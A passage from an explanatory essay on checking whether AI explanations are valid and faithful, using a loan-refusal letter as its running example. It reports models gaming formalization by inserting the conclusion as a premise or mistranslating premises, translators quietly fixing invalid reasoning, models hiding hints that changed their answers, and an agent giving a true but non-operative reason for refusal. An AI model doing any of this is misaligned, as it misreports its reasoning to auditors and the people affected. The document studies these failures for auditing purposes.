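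The 92% is weaker evidence than the 83%, because participants in that experiment received explanations that already pointed to an exception to the rule, from a source described as trustworthy, which pushed them towards the larger change. Still, they altered an average of 1.88 statements each. A specification should therefore allow for the possibility that a recipient who gets a minimal correction will abandon true beliefs along with the false one.

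### Tests of formal proofs

People who build ontologies (sets of logical statements that define the terms of a field such as medicine) have studied formal explanations for longer. In their work, a "justification" is a smallest set of statements from which a conclusion follows, so it resembles a sufficient reason more than a justification term. It leaves out all the steps between those statements and the conclusion. *Making Sense of Description Logics* examined the problems people have with such statements and related them to psychological theories of reasoning. Some of these problems involve combinations of "and", "or" and "not", the same connectives that the loan rule uses.

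The added steps can be presented in different ways. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, compared how well people understood full formal proofs drawn as trees and the same proofs written as running text. *In the Head of the Beholder* reports a series of studies that also varied the proofs' length, their interactivity and the shape of the formulas, and it found no evidence for its main hypothesis. This is a reason to be cautious about any rule that prescribes one format for everybody.

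Even experts disagree about how much detail they want. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics, the formal languages in which many ontologies are written. In one task, six of them found a condensed proof easier than a detailed one, one preferred the detailed proof, and three saw no difference. In another task, the detailed proof came out as easier. A sample of ten is too small for firm conclusions, but the results are consistent with the conversational model, in which the right number of steps depends on which steps the reader can already take.

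Research on sufficient reasons often relies on a simple length limit. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) calls size crucial to whether such reasons help, and cites a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many. That article was about how much people can distinguish and hold in memory, and did not test explanations. A limit of nine sensibly rules out lists of 457 pixels, but it is a poor legal threshold, because our applicant failed to understand an explanation with two facts.

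*Explorable Proofs* (2026) offers a better model for a test. It links a written proof to a formal version that readers can explore, and compares this with a written proof plus a chatbot. The 16 participants used both in one-hour sessions. Afterwards they answered five questions about each set of theorems and put the steps of a proof in order. The questions covered how steps depend on one another, whether each premise is necessary, and what strategies related proofs share, so a reader who had only memorised the conclusion would do badly on them.

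These participants differ greatly from the people who receive refusal letters. All but one of the 16 had taken a course on proofs. Vasileiou's delivery test required some university education, and his analysis left out 28 of the 100 participants because they had failed the planning task or had made a plan that needed no explanation. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 600 people for six experiments but also excluded those who failed the practice questions, and it warns that educated North Americans dominated the sample. Such exclusions make sense in an experiment, but a legal demand for intelligibility also protects the people who would have failed the practice questions. No one in these studies had a loan at stake or a reason to distrust the explainer.

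A regulator could require the bank to run its own test on a sample of real applicants, including people who find forms difficult. After reading the letter, our applicant should be able to say whether she would get the loan if she found a guarantor (no), if she cleared the default (no), and if she did both (yes). The lending rule determines the correct answers. A specification can set the questions and the required pass rate, but it cannot define in advance which words will enable her to answer correctly.

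## Translating a language model's explanation into logic

An agent built on a language model writes its explanations in prose. A proof checker can't read prose, so someone has to translate the explanations into formulas first. When a program does this, usually another language model, researchers call it autoformalization. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes the aim as producing formal statements that capture the meaning of a sentence. The technique is already in commercial use. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance, gives Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks as an example.

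### One letter, two translations

Suppose the agent writes to our applicant: "You do not have enough income or a guarantor, so we refused your application." Checking this takes up to five steps:

1. Split the text into claims. There are two here, and the word "so" presents the second as following from the first.
2. Translate each claim into a formula.
3. Supply the premises that the text leaves out. The letter does not mention the lending rule.
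4. Run a prover to find out whether the conclusion follows.
5. If it doesn't, repair the translation or the explanation and try again.

The second claim is R. The first could be either of these:

- ¬(I ∨ G)
- ¬I ∨ ¬G

Both formulas use "not" and "or", as the sentence does, and both are true of our applicant. But the first means that she has neither enough income nor a guarantor, while the second means only that she lacks at least one of them. The letter passes under the first translation, because R follows from that formula and the lending rule. It fails under the second because R does not follow: the formula is also true of someone with enough income, no guarantor and no default, and the bank would grant that person the loan.

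Most readers would take the letter in the first sense, but a program can easily use the second. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions cruder mistakes, in which the translation drops "for all", invents a premise, or uses both "like" and "likes", which a solver treats as unrelated. Splitting the text can also cause errors. *FaithSieve* (2026), which deals with mathematical proofs, warns that a single written step may contain several inferences, so the checker may test a different inference from the one in the text.

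### Rewriting explanations until they pass

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, built a system that covers all five steps. It takes two sentences and an explanation of why the second follows from the first. In one example, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park. The system proceeds as follows:

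1. A language model works out who does what in each sentence and writes formulas for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.
2. The model corrects syntax errors that Isabelle reports, and compares "all" and "some" with common knowledge so that it does not write "all animals are mammals".
3. Isabelle tries to prove "false" from the formulas. If it succeeds, they contradict one another and would prove anything, so the model revises them.
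4. Automated provers look for a proof of the conclusion.
5. If they find none, the model drafts a proof, Isabelle identifies the step that fails, and the model rewrites the explanation.

In the park example, the provers cannot derive "outside" from "at the park" because the explanation does not include the fact that parks are outdoors. The system tries up to ten times to repair such gaps.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The program translates one step at a time into logic, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can. A solver tests whether the new step contradicts the earlier ones or follows from them. If it does neither, a language model proposes extra premises from source documents or common sense, and the solver tests the step again. A step can fail because it contradicts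 earlier steps, because no acceptable premises support it, or because the program cannot translate it. The model that wrote the reasoning then uses the reported errors to revise it.

| System | Material | Passed as first written | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | everyday scenes | 41% | 95% |
| Quan and colleagues | science questions | 17% | 90% |
| Quan and colleagues | harder science questions | 7% | 73% |
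| Feng and colleagues | logic puzzles | 45% | 61% |
| Feng and colleagues | biomedical questions | 25% | 37% |
| Feng and colleagues | tax law | 15% | 23% |

(The first three rows are the results with DeepSeek-V3, the best of four models tested. The last three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.)

An auditor should look at the first column of percentages, because the second describes explanations that a program has rewritten. If a letter passes only after rewriting, the bank could have given the applicant a valid argument but did not. The first column also partly measures how well the translator works. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), which introduced the earlier version of Quan and colleagues' system, notes that low initial rates often came from syntax errors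 in the formulas. The prover's verdict can also vary between runs, so *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which borrows part of the method, takes a majority vote.

A high pass rate does not show that the translations are right. When Quan and colleagues removed the check on "all" and "some", the final pass rates with DeepSeek-V3 barely changed, at 96%, 93% and 70%. But people who inspected a sample of 100 translated explanations for each setting found more errors with these words, in 16%, 35% and 38% of the explanations. The prover cannot detect these errors, because a formula that wrongly covers everything is still well-formed and may even make the proof easier.

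### Steps as typed programs

Another approach makes the model write its reasoning in a checkable form from the start. It uses the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats each statement as a type in a programming language and each proof of that statement as a program of that type. A reason for D → R is a function that turns any reason for D into a reason for R. The term [a·d] from Section 2 is a program that applies the function a to the input d, and checking the proof means checking that the types match.

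*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies this to school arithmetic problems. GPT-5 writes each step as an operation with typed inputs, such as adding two amounts in dollars. A program checks the types and units and connects the valid steps in a graph. It accepts the solution if a path leads from the numbers in the problem to the answer and enough steps are valid. The strict setting requires at least 80% of steps to have valid inputs, and the relaxed setting requires at least 30%.

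The relaxed setting accepted 49% of the solutions, and 87% of those had the right answer. The strict setting accepted 43%, and 92% of those were right. In both settings, a little over 40% of the rejected solutions also had the right answer. The typed format therefore separates better solutions from worse ones. The counts are puzzling, though, because three attempts at each of 199 problems make 597 solutions, but the results cover 1,200.

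These types carry much less information than the ones in Lean, where the type is the entire statement to prove. Adding two dollar amounts passes Perrier's unit check even if the problem calls for subtracting them. Even the strict setting allows a fifth of the steps to be invalid, whereas a proof checker would reject an argument with one invalid step. A bank that adopted typed reasoning would need types as specific as "evidence that this applicant has no guarantor", and someone would still have to decide which documents count as such evidence.

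### Premises that do all the work

Most explanations leave out some premises, so a checker that added none would reject nearly all of them. When Feng and colleagues turned off the step that supplies missing premises, pass rates fell to 3.3% for logic puzzles, 2.9% for biomedical questions and 0.6% for tax law.

The danger is that the system supplies whatever premise the argument needs. Take the wrong translation of the letter, ¬I ∨ ¬G, from which R does not follow. A model looking for the missing premise could propose

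(¬I ∨ ¬G) → R,

and the prover would then accept the letter. This premise misstates the bank's policy, because it would refuse everyone without a guarantor. But it does not contradict the lending rule in our applicant's case, where both are true, so a test for contradictions lets it through. A stricter test is to require that every added premise follow from the published policy and the documents on file. A solver can apply this test, and it would find the applicant with enough income, no guarantor and no default, whom the premise gets wrong.

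Feng and colleagues use a language model to judge added premises. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the material, but rated only 77% to 81% of them as necessary. One of their examples shows how the program can seek a premise to support a bad step. The program is checking the claim that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. If the claim had been "at most 15", the solver would find the step unsupported, and the program would then prompt a language model for a premise to support it. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would instead report a contradiction, but "at most 15" is compatible with "at most 18".

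The worst premise a translation can add is the conclusion itself. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems from English into Lean and prove the answers. When the models did both tasks in one go, 98% to 99% of GPT-5's basic attempts compiled, and 94% or more of its "true" and "false" answers were correct. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well. The researchers found no systematic cheating in this setting. Even when the models were told which answer to prove and given a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, they usually reported failure if the proof did not work.

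The results changed when the researchers separated the two tasks and told the model not to alter the translation while proving. GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new premise was the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated the original premises in ways that made the proof easy.

One problem shows both failures. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the unstated fact that the last summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last summer Olympics,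 which made the proof trivial. Comparing the formulas before and after the proof reveals the first failure but not the second, which the language model judge also missed.

A bank's letter can cause the same failure because it usually contains the sentence "we refused your application". If the translator enters that sentence as the premise R, then R follows whatever else the letter says. The checker should therefore exclude the explanandum from the premises, along with facts that result from it, such as the refusal letter in Section 4.

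As with the terms in Section 3, someone must also check that the premises are true. The correct translation would yield R even if the bank had mistakenly sent the letter to someone with a high income.

### Testing the translation itself

The easiest way to check a translation is to ask another language model whether the formula matches the sentence. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested this on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half the formulas were right, and the other half each contained one deliberate error. The best model accepted 98.8% of the right formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. The models tested were small, and larger ones may be more reliable, but the result suggests that a model's approval is not enough to show that a translation is correct.

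Another test is a round trip. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, the formula back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model decides which of the three translations went wrong and has it redone. The researchers used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Only one of the 454 attempts failed to produce an initial formula. The two formulas were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules before repair, and for between 79% and 95% after it.

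The round trip misses an error if the back-translation preserves it. The formula ¬I ∨ ¬G might be translated back as "you lack enough income or you lack a guarantor", which leads to ¬I ∨ ¬G again, so the wrong translation of the letter would pass. A separate program compared the original text with the back-translation and found them unrelated or contradictory in about 16% of the rules that passed, though the program also makes mistakes. One of the researchers read 25 of the formulas without knowing the verdicts and judged 13 of the 14 that had passed to be faithful, along with 8 of the 11 that had failed. Failing the round trip is therefore only weak evidence of a bad translation.

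The rules that no method could repair often had complicated combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, or thresholds that depended on something else. Others needed a concept missing from the vocabulary. All four problems are common in lending policies.

Clark and Katz check translations without using a language model for the verdict. Their program uses a hand-built grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules to turn each reading into a formula. A solver then checks whether the proposed translation is equivalent to one of these formulas. If the program cannot complete the analysis, it gives no verdict. They tested it as a filter on three sets of logic questions, answering a question only if every sentence in it had a certified translation. All the answers were correct, but the filter let through only 26%, 70% and 57% of the questions. These questions use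 simple, artificial English, and the program would probably certify fewer sentences in a real letter. It does not recognise synonyms in general, so it might not match "guarantor" with "someone to co-sign".

Certification also shows only that the grammar allows the reading. The program sometimes accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", which is a possible reading but rarely the intended one. If the grammar allows both readings of the bank's letter, both translations will be certified. Such ambiguity is common. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation.

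The model also had difficulty repairing rejected translations. Of 500, it fixed 4.8% when it simply tried again, 22.8% when it received a diagnosis, and 62.6% when it could see the formulas the program would accept. In that last case, however, the model hardly needs to translate.

Translators also tend to improve what they translate. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged 2% of the translations of correct steps to be unfaithful, but 18% of the translations of incorrect steps. The most common cause was that the student's mistake prevented the Lean code from compiling, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A bank's translator could do the same. If the agent wrote only "you do not have a guarantor, so we refused", the translator might add the applicant's low income and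 turn a bad explanation into a good one. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires translations of invalid reasoning to be faithful too.

Rewarding a translator for code that compiles makes this worse. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that an AI can meet that standard by changing the meaning. The changed statement can even be trivial. For example, a theorem in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) states that certain functions have a highest point, one at least as high as every other. If the translator swaps the order of "some" and "every", the theorem becomes "for every point, there is some point at least as high". This is always true, because every point is as high as itself, and a prover accepts it as readily as the real theorem.

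A failed check can be equally misleading. *LeanPRM* (2026), which used Lean to label the steps of over 10,000 written proofs, set aside the steps that failed because of their encoding, and an audit found that most of these were sound. *SymDiag* (2026) tries to separate encoding errors from reasoning errors by translating each step formally, restating it critically, and flagging the steps where the two versions conflict. An auditor should have a person read the formula before telling a bank that its explanation is invalid.

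### Words without an agreed formula

Most readers would agree on what the letter about income and guarantors means. Suppose the agent had instead written, "We refused your application because it was too risky." A translator can introduce a new symbol, Risky, and add the premise Risky → R. The prover accepts this, and would accept the same sentence as an explanation of any other refusal.

Everything depends on what "risky" means, and there are several candidates:

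| Meaning of "too risky" | Result |
|---|---|
| the bank refuses such applications | circular, since it just restates R |
| D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G) | true of every refusal, but does not say which ground applied |
| ¬I ∧ ¬G | names one ground |
| the estimated chance of default is above a limit | needs the estimate, the limit and a rule that links them to the decision |

No solver can choose between these, but a program can detect that there is a choice. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that compares different formalizations of the same requirement. If they keep differing, the system treats the requirement as ambiguous and uses a case on which they differ to help clarify the wording. For the first letter, that case would be an applicant with enough income, no guarantor and no default. Someone at the bank could then say whether the letter's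 wording applies to that person. For "too risky", the bank would have to supply a definition. The method misses an ambiguity if every translation makes the same arbitrary choice.

Hedged statements can also be hard to translate. In a tax case, Feng and colleagues' program could not translate the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because its formulas cannot express possibility. The model deleted the remark, and the rest of its reasoning passed. The deletion was harmless because the answer did not depend on the remark. But if a bank's letter said that a default "may also have counted against you", deleting that sentence would remove a possible ground for the refusal that the applicant would want to dispute.

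A specification can avoid much of this by reversing the order, so that the bank's program first records a term such as [b·n] and a fixed template then turns it into the sentence "You have neither enough income nor a guarantor, and we refuse applications in that situation." The auditor checks each term and reads the template once, instead of translating every letter. This works well for a program that applies a written rule. But a language model can write the term as fluently as it writes the letter, and a valid term does not show that the model used it to decide.

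## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the output

Suppose a language model read our applicant's file and refused her because of her postcode, but its letter gives the default as the reason. The default is real, and the bank's policy makes a default a ground for refusal. A translator would turn the letter into [a·d] : R. The term is short and contains no sums, its premises are all true, and the default is a sufficient reason for refusal under the lending rule. The letter therefore meets every condition on form and truth, but it misstates why the model refused her.

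Let P mean that the applicant lives in one of certain postcodes, as ours does, and suppose that the agent refuses exactly when P is true. An auditor could find this out by running the agent on altered copies of her file:

| File | Lending rule | This agent |
|---|---|---|
| as submitted | refused | refused |
| only the postcode changed | refused | granted |
| default cleared and income raised | granted | refused |

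But nothing in the letter would prompt the auditor to change the postcode, and a real file contains many other details. The agent might also refuse on either ground, the default or the postcode (R := D ∨ P). Changing only the postcode would then make no difference for our applicant, who also has a default, so the auditor needs test files that contain no other ground for refusal.

### Reading the reason from the record

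For some agents, none of this guesswork is necessary. Programmers have long built agents out of explicit beliefs, goals and plans, an approach called belief–desire–intention. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A loan agent in this style could have three plans for the goal "decide the application":

1. If there is a default, refuse.
2. If there is neither enough income nor a guarantor, refuse.
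3. Otherwise, grant the loan.

Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpeaX*, describe how to explain such an agent from its execution record. They use Jason, a programming language that runs the first plan whose condition holds. The record contains each action, the beliefs at that moment and the plan chosen, all with time stamps. When someone asks why the agent did x at time t, a separate program collects three kinds of factors from the record:

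- Desires: the goals for which the agent adopted the plans that led to x.
- Beliefs: the conditions of those plans, any preconditions of x that earlier steps had not already brought about, and the conditions that failed for alternative plans.
- Preferences: any preference that made the agent choose this plan over another that it could also have used.

For our applicant, the factors are the goal of deciding the application and the belief that there is a default. Her income is not a factor because the agent never reached the second plan. For someone with no default, too little income and no guarantor, the factors include the insufficient income, the missing guarantor, and the absence of a default on file, which made the first plan's condition fail. In Section 7, the recipient needed this last fact to know why the bank had refused.

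Winikoff and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that picks up garbage at time 2. The explanation lists the robot's goals, its belief that there was garbage at its location, and the fact that the plan for a clean location did not apply. The time stamps matter because the robot repeats the same actions, and an explanation of one pick-up should not cite the conditions of another.

These explanations are faithful because the conditions they cite are the ones the agent tested when it chose its plan. Without a default, the first plan would not have run. If someone asks about an action the agent never performed, the program returns no explanation.

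The method depends on a complete record, and in the robot example the researchers translated the record into the explainer's format by hand. They also assume that each action appears in only one plan, so a programmer would have to give the two refusals different names. They accept that some of their assumptions may add extra factors to an explanation and do not count this as an error, but it would be an error in a refusal letter, which should not include a ground that played no part in the decision.

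A bigger problem arises if a language model supplies one of the beliefs. Suppose a plan refuses anyone who is "risky" and a language model decides who is risky. The record then correctly shows that the belief that someone is risky led to the refusal, but not that the postcode led to that belief. Winikoff and colleagues warn that explanations become harder to trace when language models generate the plans. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for agents with such components.

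Montese's own method uses observed behaviour, without needing an internal record, to estimate how likely an agent is to fulfil a given desire from its current situation. For example, it might explain that a self-driving car braked for a merging vehicle because it had a strong intention to avoid collisions. The analyst has to list the possible desires first, so the method cannot find a desire such as "avoid certain postcodes" if it is not on the list.

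### Planting a reason and looking for it

A neural network can also produce a complete record of its computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this record is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The record consists of numbers that are not labelled with concepts such as "default" or "postcode".

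A chain of thought is easy to read, but it may not describe what produced the answer. The process inside the model is hard to inspect, so researchers usually test this by changing something in the prompt and comparing the results.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. In a further test, reinforcement learning made the models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this in their reasoning in under 2% of cases. These figures come from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the main experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights.

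Young used 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. One hint only rearranged the options, so there was no text to acknowledge. The results for the other five were:

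| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| you chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| the question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

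The rates also depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's second method searched for keywords first and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The overall rate by this method was 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by this method (98.9%) but seventh by the other (68.3%). For the professor hint, the two rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor as acknowledgement, even if the reasoning then presents the answer as the result of independent work. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

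Young ran each version of a question only once, so some answers may also have changed by chance. Such changes would lower the rate, especially for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers.

Young's comparison of the models' reasoning with their final answers matters more for letters, because a bank's customer usually sees only the final text. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answers in only 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but this goes further than the evidence, because the prompt only asked them to select an answer, not to justify it. Still, an auditor who can read the reasoning will see some influences that a customer would miss.

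Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them, though less of it in models trained to reason at length. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports it with different arguments. For example, a loan agent might answer "yes" both when asked whether the bank should lend to someone and when asked whether it should refuse.

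An auditor could adapt Young's design by changing the postcode in a sample of files. Whenever this changes the decision, the original letter should mention the postcode. A specification can state this requirement precisely if it fixes the facts to vary, the sample, the judge and the required rate. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a letter that mentions the postcode may still be wrong about everything else, and the test covers only influences that someone thought to vary. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the view that such tests measure the consistency of outputs, not what happens inside the model.

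The bank could also give the language model less to decide. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. A loan agent could use the model only to extract D, I and G from the documents and let ordinary code apply the lending rule. The code's record would then be faithful. The postcode could still affect how generously the model reads payslips, but an auditor can compare the three extracted facts with the documents. Young notes that such methods do not extend to open-ended reasoning.

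### Explanations that shorten a proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Their explanations also need a test of correctness. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging them by how much they help to prove something about the network.

The statement to prove is that the network's average score is at least b. The proof has two parts:

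- a program C that computes a number from the network's weights;
- an argument that, for every network of this design, that number is never higher than the true score.

Running C on a particular network gives b, the score the network is guaranteed to reach, and the number of operations C performs measures the length of the proof. C could try every possible input, which would give the exact score but take far too long for any realistic network. At the other extreme, it could guarantee only a score of 0, which requires no computation. A good explanation allows a shorter proof, a higher guarantee or both.

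Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a transformer (the design behind language models) with a single layer and about 8,300 weights. The networks had learned to give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy the number that received the most. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

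| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the inside | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| the network's division into separate parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is much shorter because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The network's design ensures that if it handles the relevant simple sequences correctly, it also handles the more complicated ones.

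The method tests faithfulness because the proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation omits, so the guarantee drops if the explanation omits something that matters. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length that relied on the same simplification, guarantees were higher for the networks that the simplification fitted better.

A lender could try to prove that the network follows the lending rule on at least 99% of files, whatever the postcode. No valid proof could exist if the network often followed the postcode instead. But agreement with the rule does not show how the network reaches its decisions, as the two programs that check the file in different orders illustrate. Proof length may help show this, because an account that matches the network's own steps should usually make the proof shorter.

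*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used the method to compare rival explanations. Its main example was a set of networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had disagreed about the algorithm such networks use. A checking program takes the weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. This figure must never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is false, so an explanation cannot succeed by simply asserting that the network is accurate. Wu and colleagues' new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input. They obtained no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This is evidence against the earlier explanations, although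 someone else might find a better proof based on them.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for another small network, one that adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple, and because researchers can use them to grade explanations found by other methods.

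All these networks are tiny, and the approach has trouble with larger ones. Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's components separately. Each simplification caused only a small error, but the proof had to allow for the worst combination of these errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice.

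### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, supported this work but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between the parts of a network, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though it would be strange if this were false.

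ARC's alternative is a heuristic argument, which assumes by default that things are unrelated and gives a best estimate from whatever structure someone has pointed out. New information can overturn such an argument, as it can the defeasible reasons in Section 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced the idea as a possible third option beside interpretability and formal verification. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

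ARC grades such arguments by adding the surprise in the explanation's arbitrary details to the surprise that remains in the behaviour once one has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event of probability p has log₂(1/p) bits. ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

| Pattern pointed out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
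|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is an "or" | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also how the "not" gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also that each "and" in one half matches an "or" in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss and counts for one bit, which makes 256 bits in total. An "or" gate with random inputs gives "true" three quarters of the time, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) bits. The last row shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, so the whole circuit has the form F ∨ ¬F, which is always true. The best explanation is also a proof in this case, but it may not be in others.

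Since 2025, ARC has worked towards a more concrete goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. The principle states that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type an explanation not much longer than its list of weights, such that:

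1. For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve on average.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it derives the estimate from the network's structure.

The first version allowed the explanation to contain the answer, like the translations in Section 10 in which the translator added the conclusion as a premise. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

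The third condition has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs, but a rough argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the hundred results only for those inputs and keep its estimate for all others at 0, unless the network's structure gave a reason to treat them as similar. An auditor who tries a thousand files and finds no effect of the postcode is also relying on sampling.

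These explanations would not help our applicant, because ARC expects them to be as long as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to humans. The principle also does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. ARC instead hopes to build the explanation during training, as the network acquires its structure. An auditor who received only the finished network and an explanation from the bank would therefore have less protection than one who could run the checking program for compact proofs.

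*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the main published result so far. It gives a method for estimating the average output of randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates how the values in each layer are distributed, using their averages, correlations and more complex relationships, without running the network. The paper proves that for networks of fixed depth and growing width n, the method can match the accuracy of sampling in 1/n of the time, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a certain class of networks and a small enough error tolerance. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

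None of these networks had been trained. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. The estimator can safely ignore some complex relationships in a random network, but training can make them important, so it would need advice about which ones to track. A public contest has since moved to larger random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, entrants had to handle networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep by 17 October 2026.

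All this rests on the belief that whenever a network does something very unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. ARC has turned one form of this belief into a mathematical conjecture about the limits of interpretability. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and a co-author, 2025) proposes a class of random networks for studying that conjecture.

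If the belief is right, an agent that refuses people by postcode has something in its weights that explains why. Finding it is a separate task from recognising that a correct decision came about in the wrong way, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Mechanistic anomaly detection would apply directly to our applicant, whose refusal was correct under the lending rule even though the rule played no part in it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner".
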